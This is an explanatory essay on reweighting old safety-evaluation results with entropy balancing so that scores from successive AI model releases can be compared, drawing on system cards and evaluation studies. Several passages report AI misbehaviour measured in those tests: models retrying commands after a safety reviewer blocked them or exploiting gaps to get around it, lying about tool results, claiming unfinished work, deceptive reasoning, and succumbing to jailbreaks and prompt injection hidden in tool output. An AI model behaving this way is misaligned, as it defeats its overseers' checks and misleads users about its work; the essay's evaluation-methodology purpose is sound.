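# Using entropy balancing to compare AI safety results across model releases

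## Why safety scores from two releases may not be comparable

Companies that build large language models test each new release for unsafe behaviour, and the largest publish the results in a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities and behaviour. Readers usually want to know whether the new release is safer than the one before it. Comparing the two scores works well enough when both models answered the same prompts under the same conditions, but often the prompts or conditions differ. Test writers retire prompts that every recent model handles well and add others as attackers change their methods, so the two scores may come from quite different tests.

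Entropy balancing is a statistical method that can correct some of these comparisons. It weights each prompt in the old model's recorded results so that the old test set resembles the new one in its measured characteristics. Hainmueller's *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (2012) introduced the method for observational studies in political science, where people who received a treatment, such as reading a newspaper that endorsed a party, differ from those who did not. The prompts in two test sets written a year apart differ in much the same way.

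### The failure rate as an average over prompts

Some safety scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of prompts with a fixed scoring procedure. Others come from red teaming, in which people or other models try to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. They often use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. Both kinds of test need a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is a failure. The failure rate is the share of responses judged unsafe, averaged over a stated mix of prompts. Red teamers more often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals that the judge counts as achieved.

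The mix of prompts is part of the definition. Suppose the prompts fall into types, and write $s_k$ for the share of prompts of type $k$ and $f_k$ for the model's failure rate on that type. The overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k s_k f_k .$$

The rates $f_k$ depend on the model, its settings and the judge, while the shares $s_k$ depend only on who put the test together. A developer who changes the shares will get a different $F$ for the same model, unless the model fails equally often on every type or the changes cancel out.

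In an invented example, a developer has two releases, A and B, and tested A on 1,000 prompts of four types. A single-turn prompt is one message and one reply, and a multi-turn prompt is a longer conversation.

| Prompt type (invented data) | Prompts | Release A's failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, single-turn | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Plain, multi-turn | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Jailbreak, single-turn | 400 | 10% | 40 |
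| Jailbreak, multi-turn | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.8% | 78 |

Jailbreaks make up half of this set and account for 70 of the 78 failures. For release B, the developer wrote 1,000 new prompts, of which 20% are jailbreaks and 50% are multi-turn, and the model fails on 5.0% of the new set. The raw failure rate therefore falls by 2.8 percentage points, from 7.8% to 5.0%, but it is unclear how much of that fall is due to the model.

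Two changes in the prompt mix affect the failure rate in opposite directions. Jailbreaks fell from 50% of prompts to 20%, which makes the test easier and would by itself have lowered release A's failure rate to about 4.1%. But multi-turn prompts, which are harder, rose from 20% to 50%. That change alone would have raised release A's failure rate to about 11.3%. Readers can't tell from the two headline scores which effect is larger.

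A significance test does not help here. With 1,000 prompts on each side, a 95% confidence interval for the hypothetical fall runs from roughly 0.7 to 4.9 points, so the improvement would be statistically significant. The interval accounts for random sampling within each set of prompts, but not for differences in the kinds of prompts the two sets contain. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Readers would dismiss that result however many patients took part.

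Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which is undefined until someone states what counts as success, which distribution of harmful prompts is in view, and under what conditions the attacker works. They say a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. In the invented example, both scores might be excellent measurements, but the problem is with the first condition, because one score describes a population of prompts that is half jailbreaks and the other a population that is one-fifth jailbreaks.

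### Test sets that changed in 2026

Developers acknowledge this problem in their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes multi-turn tests in which another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation toward harm. Before this release, Anthropic substantially revised the tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect current threats, and warned that scores for earlier models might differ from those in earlier cards. It ran earlier models on the revised tests, which is the cleanest remedy. It could not do this for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had withdrawn in response to a US export control directive, so the chart shows "n/a" for them. Any scores those two models had on the older tests can't be compared directly with scores on the revised ones, a gap that reweighting might fill.

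The Sonnet 5 results also show how much a single type of prompt can affect a score. On harmful single-turn prompts without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Sonnet 5 failed 3.35% of the time and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, failed 2.29% of the time. Anthropic traced the gap mainly to exchanges about illegal substances, where advice on reducing harm sometimes went on to give specific doses. A test set with fewer drug questions would presumably have shown a smaller gap. With claude.ai's system prompt, Sonnet 5 failed less often than Sonnet 4.6, at 0.80% compared with 1.71%. Weighting the prompts could not correct for a difference in system prompts, because the system prompt is a test condition that is separate from the mix of prompts.

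OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on two versions of the same test. The test concerns Auto-review, a feature of the coding agent Codex in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. The tested model fails if it retries a similar command after a block or exploits a gap in the setup to get around the reviewer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs on the version OpenAI published on September 3 and in 7.3% on what the company called a "slightly updated" version, published on September 22.

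Even a difference this small can change a comparison between models. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed in 4.3% of runs on the updated version, which is 0.7 percentage points below Sol's old failure rate and 3.0 points below its new one. The prompts may not explain all of the change in Sol's score. OpenAI notes that comparison scores for models already on the market may come from later versions of those models, and some of the change could be chance. It also advises that scores from earlier cards are usually not directly comparable with the latest ones, because policies, judges and datasets change over time.

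A category's name doesn't reliably show whether its test has changed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the "hate" category now includes "harassment", which used to be separate, so a "hate" score from an earlier card covers a narrower set of prompts. OpenAI also renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the underlying test. A reader who matched scores by name would therefore compare "hate" scores that cover different prompts and miss the comparison between "violence" and "gore", which use the same test.

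Sometimes a developer changes a test and judges that the change matters little. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported scores on CoBench, an internal test of how well a model diagnoses real engineering problems. The test used slightly more problems than before. Anthropic called the new scores "not directly comparable" with the old ones but said it did not believe the extra problems had a large effect. CoBench measures capability rather than safety, though the same thing happens with safety tests. The developer's judgment may well be right, but a reader who has only the two totals cannot check it.

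Scores are also harder to compare when test writers pick prompts because an earlier model failed on them. For one of the jailbreak tests in the Astra card, OpenAI used attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in that test, against 97.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly, given where the prompts came from, and cautioned that its score does not represent performance on real traffic. The comparison favors the newer model even though both faced the same prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, which helps check whether Astra had merely learned to handle familiar attacks but does not remove the bias against Sol.

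### The comparison to aim for

A fair comparison keeps the mix of prompts the same and changes only the model. The source set is the prompts the developer used to test the old model, together with the recorded results. The target population is the prompts and users the comparison should apply to, usually those of the new deployment. A covariate is a measured characteristic of a prompt, conversation or user, such as language or number of turns. A weight is a number that sets how much a source prompt counts in the average.

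In the invented example the 1,000 new prompts stand for the target population. The quantity wanted is release A's failure rate on the new mix, to set against release B's 5.0%. Call it $m$. The raw fall then splits into two parts:

$$7.8 - 5.0 = (7.8 - m) + (m - 5.0).$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the prompts, with release A held fixed. The second is the difference between the models on the new prompts. Both use release A's mean score on the new prompts. Hainmueller defines the corresponding quantity for observational studies as the mean outcome in the source population if its covariates had the same distribution as in the target. For a handful of prompt types, this is the earlier sum with the same $f_k$ for release A, but with each old $s_k$ replaced by that type's share in the target.

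One could just as reasonably ask how release B would have done on the old mix. The answer may differ, since B may have improved more on jailbreaks than on plain prompts. But anyone deciding whether to deploy B will normally care about the prompts it will receive.

Even in the invented example, $m$ can't be calculated from the two published percentages alone. It also depends on how many of the 200 new jailbreaks are also multi-turn, the type on which release A fails 30% of the time. If none are, $m$ is 4.3%, and release B is slightly worse than release A. If all of them are, $m$ is 7.7%, and nearly all of the fall in the failure rate is due to the change of model. Both figures assume that A's failure rate on each type carries over to the new prompts.

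The choice of target also matters, because a new test set is rarely a sample of what users send. OpenAI built its "challenging prompts" tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Matching an old test to a new one of this kind shows which model does better on difficult cases, but not how often either would fail in ordinary use. Estimating that requires deployment traffic as the target. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, drawing representative conversations from the previous model's users and having the candidate model write the next reply.

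Deployment traffic changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT and found that they often varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed when a new model arrived. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those periods, so the changing mix of conversations is only one possible cause. Still, anyone who names "deployment traffic" as the target should say which product and which weeks it comes from.

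With four types of prompt and a full count of each, finding $m$ takes a few multiplications. But Anthropic's single-turn tests alone span 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations before adding attack style or prompt length, and an old test set may have few prompts or none in many of the finer cells. Entropy balancing avoids the cell-by-cell count. It finds positive weights for the source prompts that make chosen covariate averages match the target exactly, while staying as close as possible to their starting weights. This relies on the assumptions that every kind of prompt in the target also occurs in the source set, and that the old model would fail equally often in both sets on prompts with the same balanced covariates.

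## When to rerun a model instead of reweighting its old results

Reweighting estimates a number that a developer can often measure directly. If release A still runs, the developer in the invented example can give it the 1,000 new prompts, score its answers with the judge that scored release B, and measure $m$. The 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points if $m$ lies between 4.3% and 7.7%. This method doesn't require assuming that release A's failure rate on each prompt type carries over from the old set, and it works even if nobody recorded what makes a prompt hard. Rerunning the old model on the new prompts is therefore better whenever it is possible, with reweighting as a fallback.

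### Rerunning the old model, the new model or both

Ideally, both models take the same test at the same time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and held each conversation fixed up to the final reply. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra then each wrote that reply, and a monitoring model looked for serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It raised 73 flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). The mix of tasks can't explain the gap, because both models had the same tasks. Leaving out tasks where either model voiced a suspicion of being tested doesn't shrink the gap. Each model ran with its own system prompt, so the comparison is between the models as deployed with those prompts.

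Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI could already measure how often GPT-5.5 failed in real ChatGPT conversations. It still reran GPT-5.5 in simulation to compare it with a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Simulated conversations differ from real ones in many small ways, such as how a search tool responds, and comparing simulated results with real ones would count these as differences between the models. Running both models through the same simulation removes any error that multiplies their failure rates equally, but not an error that affects one model more than the other.

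Old results can become unusable even for the company that produced them. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation too much for the numbers to be comparable. A developer that keeps its old models available can rerun them whenever the test setup changes.

Rerunning a model on fixed text prompts usually takes little work. Tests of agents, which use tools and change things outside the conversation, take more because someone has to recreate the environment the agent acts in. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated customer-service conversations at the bank Nubank. A batch of 100 ran in under ten minutes, but connecting the simulation to the bank's systems took most of the engineering effort. Tools that would have changed real records returned synthetic responses, so the simulation did not test persistent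 state or side effects. Recreating the tools as they were a year ago to rerun an old model would presumably be harder still.

If the old model is gone but the developer still has the old prompts, it can run the new model on them. This gives a fair comparison on the old population, which may not be the population that matters. Suppose another hypothetical release halved release A's failure rate on jailbreaks and changed nothing else. On the old mix, where jailbreaks cause 70 of the 78 failures, the overall failure rate would fall by 3.5 percentage points. On the new mix, it would fall by 1 to 3 points, depending on how many of the jailbreaks are multi-turn. A developer who quoted the 3.5-point drop would overstate the improvement for users of the new deployment.

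Old prompts may also have become so easy that they no longer show a difference between two recent models. OpenAI's Connectors test hides malicious instructions in the text that a tool returns. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks and GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8%, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both resisted 100.0%. OpenAI dropped the test for Astra. Running a new model on prompts like these would confirm that it had not got worse, but could not show any further improvement.

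### Cases that leave only the old records

A model can't be rerun if it is no longer available, as was the case with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when Anthropic revised its surveillance tests. Anthropic could still have run Sonnet 5 on the old prompts, but that would have compared the models on threats it no longer considered current.

Human red teaming is expensive to repeat, and it can't be replayed like a fixed list of prompts. In the multi-turn jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on Astra, automated attackers adjusted each message to the model's last answer, much as a person would. A transcript of such an attack contains replies to the old model, but another model would have answered differently and the attacker would have tried something else. A proper rerun means attacking again, with testers who have learned new tricks in the meantime. Even automated attacks can require a lot of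 computing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. Studies that measure how much a model helps volunteers with a dangerous task are also hard to repeat, because they need new volunteers for each model. People who have done the task once are no longer novices.

Outside evaluators often have neither the time nor the access to rerun anything. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It wanted to compare how often Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning referred to being tested, but it could not see Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead. Reweighting would not have helped, because Apollo had no record of Sol's reasoning to weight. Readers of system cards have even less data, usually just a total score for each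 category of test.

To reweight old results, an evaluator needs each prompt's result and covariates, or at least a table of failures by prompt type. The four-row table for release A would be enough to match the mix of those four types, but the headline figure of 7.8% alone would not.

### What happened when OpenAI reran old conversations

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues is a large example of running a new model on old prompts. But their aim was to predict failure rates in the new deployment, so they could check afterwards how much using old prompts had made their predictions less accurate.

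The team drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use. They kept each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and the candidate model wrote the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions for each type of failure, labelled only that reply. Once the candidate was in use, the team applied the same judge to its real replies and compared the two failure rates. The method doesn't capture how a user would react to the new model over several turns, but early experiments with longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement.

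The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, Codex, API access and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mostly concern ordinary chat. The judge checked for 20 types of failure, some involving disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and others involving deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

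For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which cover only disallowed content. The other assumed that the new model would fail as often as its predecessor had in deployment.

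The simulation was good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Among disallowed-content types whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 types, it was correct for 84% of such changes. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the tests recorded no failures for either model and so predicted no direction. When smaller changes in disallowed content are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

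Predicting the rates themselves proved harder. Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that probably comes from the wide spread between types, since GPT-5.4's actual rates ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. A forecaster who merely knew which failures are common would also get a high correlation. The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal in quality:

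| Failure type (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tool results rose threefold, and the simulation predicted the rise, which an assumption of no change would have missed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

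Across all 20 types of failure, the simulation's forecasts did slightly worse on average than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). The planned test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of failures. This gives the most weight to common failures, so the misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the success on lying about tools. The forecasts as registered had looked better (p = 0.20) until the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

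Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a prediction of "no change" hard to improve on. The simulation came closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer can't choose the better method for each type because it doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

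### How much of the error came from changed prompts

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its simulated rate on openings from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its actual rate. Then

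$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}} .$$

The changed-prompts ratio compares the same model in the same simulation on two sets of openings. The test-environment ratio compares simulation with reality, keeping the source of the prompts fixed. Because the ratios are multiplied together, an overestimate in one can offset an underestimate in the other and make a forecast look accurate by luck.

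The test environment accounted for most of the error in the worst cases, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 types would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that most of the environment error arose because it generated simulated replies with different software from the software that serves real users, a mismatch it has since fixed. Errors from tools are harder to fix, since a web search or a file may return something different from one day to the next. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, argues that a faithful environment is generally easier to achieve than prompts that match future use. OpenAI's later measurements for GPT-5.5 do look better on environment error, with a median of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for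 misaligned behavior.

Reweighting prompts can reduce only the error caused by changes in the prompts. If an old result came from a test whose tools behaved unrealistically, reweighting would carry that flaw into the new estimate, perhaps with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The test environment is therefore usually the first thing to get right when comparing adjacent releases.

Reweighting could add a modest but not trivial benefit by comparison. Only four of the 27 changes in disallowed-content rates between successive releases were clearly larger than 2.5-fold, so a shift in prompts that changed rates by that much could hide or imitate most of the real differences between models. But 2.5-fold was the worst of 20 failure types, and some of it may be chance, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 is about two cases in a sample of 200,000. For most failure types, the correction between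 adjacent releases would probably be small.

That conclusion may not carry over to other comparisons, for two reasons. The changed-prompts ratio describes how GPT-5.4 responded to the shift, and an older model might have responded more or less strongly. The ratio also describes ordinary traffic on a single product, where the older conversations took place about six weeks to three and a half months before the newer ones. Test writers can change the mix of prompts much faster than users do. With one decision, they can cut jailbreaks from half the prompts to a fifth, as in the invented example, and reweighting may matter a great deal in such cases.

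A large change in what a model can do is harder to handle by reweighting. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a change. Users who find that a model can now control a browser or work unattended will give it tasks they would never have given its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI gave the Astra card an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Logs of an earlier chat product presumably contain few tasks like the ones dots do, and if they contain none, no set of weights can represent those tasks. The 2.5-fold figure doesn't apply here because it comes from a shift between two versions of much the same chat service.

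### A decision procedure

1. Name the target population, and find out whether the exact old version still runs with its original system prompt and settings. If it does, run both models on the new prompts, with one judge and one test environment. If money is short, run the old model on a random sample. In the invented example, 500 prompts would give its failure rate to within roughly two points.
2. If the old model is gone and the decision concerns the old population, perhaps because the product's users have hardly changed, run the new model on the old prompts and report the result as a comparison on the old mix.
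3. If the decision concerns the new population, or a new run would cost too much, obtain the old results prompt by prompt. Check that the judge, system prompt and tools match those of the new test. A new judge can rescore saved responses, but if the old tools behaved differently and nobody can rerun the test, don't use weights to cover the mismatch.
4. Reweight the old results for the kinds of prompt that occur in both sets. For uses the old model never faced, report the new model's failure rate on its own.
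5. Test very rare failures separately. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and reweighting a sample that contains no such failures will still give a rate of zero.

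## Preparing the old and new results for comparison

Before calculating weights, an evaluator has to make the old and new results measure the same thing, because weights can't correct for a difference in judges or test conditions. The evaluator then chooses which population of prompts to match and which characteristics to match on.

### Making the measurements match

Chouldechova and colleagues call their two requirements for a meaningful comparison conceptual coherence (comparable quantities) and measurement validity (accurate scores). Two scores lack conceptual coherence if the tests allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer method had drawn 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings,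 and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The older method got a single response. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K .$$

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ = 1% and $K$ is 392, the result is 98%, which would make the model look almost completely unsafe.

An evaluator can't work out how many prompts will succeed over repeated attempts from the average single-attempt success rate alone. If every prompt has a 20% chance of eliciting a harmful response, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. But if a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, and the share that succeed at least once stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reran Llama 2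 models on 100 harmful prompts. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are), while the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

If the old records include every attempt, the evaluator can use the first attempt at each prompt and do the same for the new model. If they include only the best of many, the evaluator has to test the new model with the same number of attempts, chosen in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to fix afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

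Judges cause subtler trouble. Let $\alpha$ be a model's true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's responses. But the judge's scores put the failure rate at 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and 76% of the second's, and wrongly flags 30% of the first system's safe responses and 16% of the second's. The judge is harsher on the first system, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

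When failures are rare, false alarms matter more than missed failures. If the true failure rate is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 2% of safe responses would report a rate of 6.4%, and about three in ten of its flags would be wrong.

The first remedy is to take release A's stored responses and score them with the judge that scored release B. This removes differences between judges, but one judge can still treat two models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Other work has found that AI judges favor their own outputs. So people should also check a random sample of each model's responses, including some that the judge passed, and estimate $t$ and $f$ for each model. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives

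$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f},$$

which returns 50% for both systems in the example. The judge's errors may also vary with the type of prompt. In that case the evaluator should make the correction within each type before weighting, if there are enough checked responses to do so.

The system prompt must also match, as the Sonnet 5 results showed, and so must reasoning effort, which is how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a curve of results across effort levels instead of a single score, which makes it easier to find the result at the matching level. The available tools and the limit on response length should be the same too. The old system card's change log is also worth reading because it may list corrected scores. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had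 misconfigured the earlier runs.

### Choosing the target population

The new test set is the easiest target to use, because Release B's score can be used without weights and the evaluator can read every prompt and measure whatever seems relevant. The comparison then shows which release does better on that particular test.

If the target is production traffic, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, release B's test set may differ from it too, in which case both sets of results need weights. Suppose that in the invented example 1% of real prompts are jailbreaks and 40% are multi-turn, with multi-turn prompts equally common among jailbreaks and plain prompts. Release A's failure rate on that mix is about 2.4%. Release B's 5.0% is not comparable, because it comes from a test in which one prompt in five is a jailbreak, and comparing the two rates directly would make B look twice as bad as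 A.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the correction, which weights each item by its type's share of deployment divided by its type's share of the benchmark. If jailbreak status were the only covariate, an old jailbreak prompt would get a weight of 1/50 and a new one 1/20.

Weighting prompts to match ordinary traffic nearly removes attacks from the average, so it is a poor way to study deliberate misuse. It may also be impossible with the prompts available. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the chatbot queries. On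 a measure based on meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. Few prompts in such a benchmark could stand in for everyday requests, however they were weighted. The paper adds that a benchmark far from ordinary use might still be close to real attacks, but its data can't show whether this is so.

For misuse, the better target is usually a stated threat model, which describes the attackers, their goals and what counts as success. The evaluator writes down the mix of attacks that the comparison should represent, perhaps based on incident reports. If the threat model for the invented example consists entirely of jailbreaks, 70% of them multi-turn, release A's failure rate is 24%. The same 1,000 recorded results give 2.4% when weighted to match ordinary traffic. Both rates are legitimate, but readers need to know which one the evaluator is reporting. The shares in a threat model are partly guesswork,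 and publishing them lets others substitute their own.

### Choosing covariates

A useful covariate is defined the same way in both sets, takes its value before the tested response, and is related to both failure and the change in mix. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a statistical paper on medical trials, states the last condition formally. Carrying the level of an outcome from one population to another requires every covariate that predicts the outcome and is distributed differently in the two populations. Carrying over the difference between two treatments can require fewer, because only the covariates that change the size of the difference matter. A developer with old results only for release A has to carry over A's failure rate, and so needs all the covariates that meet the last condition. If the developer had run both releases on the old prompts, they could carry over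 the difference instead.

Balancing every recorded covariate can make the comparison less precise. Suppose 5% of old prompts and 50% of new ones end with a full stop. Matching that share gives each old prompt with a full stop ten times its original weight, and 1,000 old prompts become about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones. If punctuation has nothing to do with failure, this loss of precision brings no benefit. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) proves a similar result for a related weighting method. Adding a covariate that has shifted but is unrelated to the treatment effect or to the other covariates always increases the variance in large samples, and a stronger shift increases it more. Adding a covariate that helps explain the effect but hasn't shifted tends to improve precision.

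It makes sense to choose covariates based on what is already known about why models fail. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) similarly chose covariates for its reanalysis of a medical trial based on earlier work on what predicted the outcome. The evaluator should also settle the list before seeing how it affects the comparison, since anyone who tries ten lists can report the one that gives the most flattering result. Zhang and colleagues likewise want the variables that define their performance profiles to be chosen in advance to suit the question, instead of automatically combining all the available metadata.

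Harm category is the obvious first covariate. Category names are unreliable, as OpenAI's changes to "hate" and "violence" showed, so one person or classifier should relabel both sets of prompts. Even an accurate label can cover very different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two. A second label for whether a full answer would break the policy separates these cases.

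The language of a prompt often matters and is easy to measure, but old test sets may include too few languages. Anthropic ran its single-turn tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Weighting cannot add Spanish prompts to an English-only test set, so the evaluator would have to limit the comparison to English or assume that the old model failed equally often in every language.

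Length should mean the length of the user's text, counted the same way in both sets. The number of turns needs more care because it depends on the product. In its June *Economic Index* report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) looked at conversations that produced a blog post or article. Although the requests were similar, the median conversation in its chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Matching on turns but not on product would treat a quick chat question and a long piece of delegated work as alike.

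Tool access may matter even more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use. For the six types of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the other types. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to WildChat's short, mostly non-agentic conversations, although the two groups of failures differ in other ways too. The covariate to record is which tools the model could use, not whether it used them, because tool use is part of its response.

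For attacks, the technique matters (role-play, encoded text, or a string of odd characters at the end), and so does the model the attackers developed it on. An attack tuned against release A will usually work better on A than one developed on another model. If testers tuned the old attacks to A and the new ones to B, weighting the old results estimates how A does against attackers who have studied A. That may be the fairest comparison with B, but it doesn't estimate how A would have done on B's prompts.

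The type of user is often the hardest variable to record. Anthropic (2026) studied Claude conversations from a week in February and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and use case. Success meant that users got what they wanted, but someone skilled at getting useful answers may also be skilled at getting harmful ones. Benchmark prompts have no user and red teamers are not typical customers, so at best an evaluator can record how experienced each tester was and treat other differences between users as unmeasured.

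### Turns that the old model helped to shape

The final length of a conversation depends partly on how the model behaved, unlike an ordinary covariate. In a hypothetical test, attackers try up to three times and stop as soon as they succeed. Each try succeeds 30% of the time against an old model and 10% against a new one. The attackers and their goals are the same for both models, so the true failure rates, 65.7% and 27.1%, need no adjustment.

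| Conversation ends after | Old model: share of conversations | Old model: failure rate | New model: share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 30% | 100% | 10% |
| Two tries | 21% | 100% | 9% |
| Three tries | 49% | 30% | 81% |

Balancing on conversation length gives more weight to the old model's three-try conversations, because the new model has more conversations of that length. The old model had resisted the first two tries in those conversations, so its weighted failure rate falls to 43.3%. The gap between the models shrinks from 38.6 percentage points to 16.2, which hides more than half of a real improvement.

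The same problem affects anything the user writes after the model's first reply. A frustrated tone or a switch to a new jailbreak may be a reaction to a refusal. Covariates that are safe to balance on include the opening message, the attacker's assigned goal, and the test's turn limit.

Some tests hold the earlier conversation fixed and score only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulation. The earlier turns are then part of the prompt, and the evaluator can count them. It still helps to record which model wrote the earlier replies, since a five-turn history full of refusals differs from one full of compliance.

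Zhang and colleagues use information gathered after the response, such as a judge's score or the model's stated confidence, to make their estimates more precise. They don't use it to define the groups, because doing so would change the quantity they are estimating.

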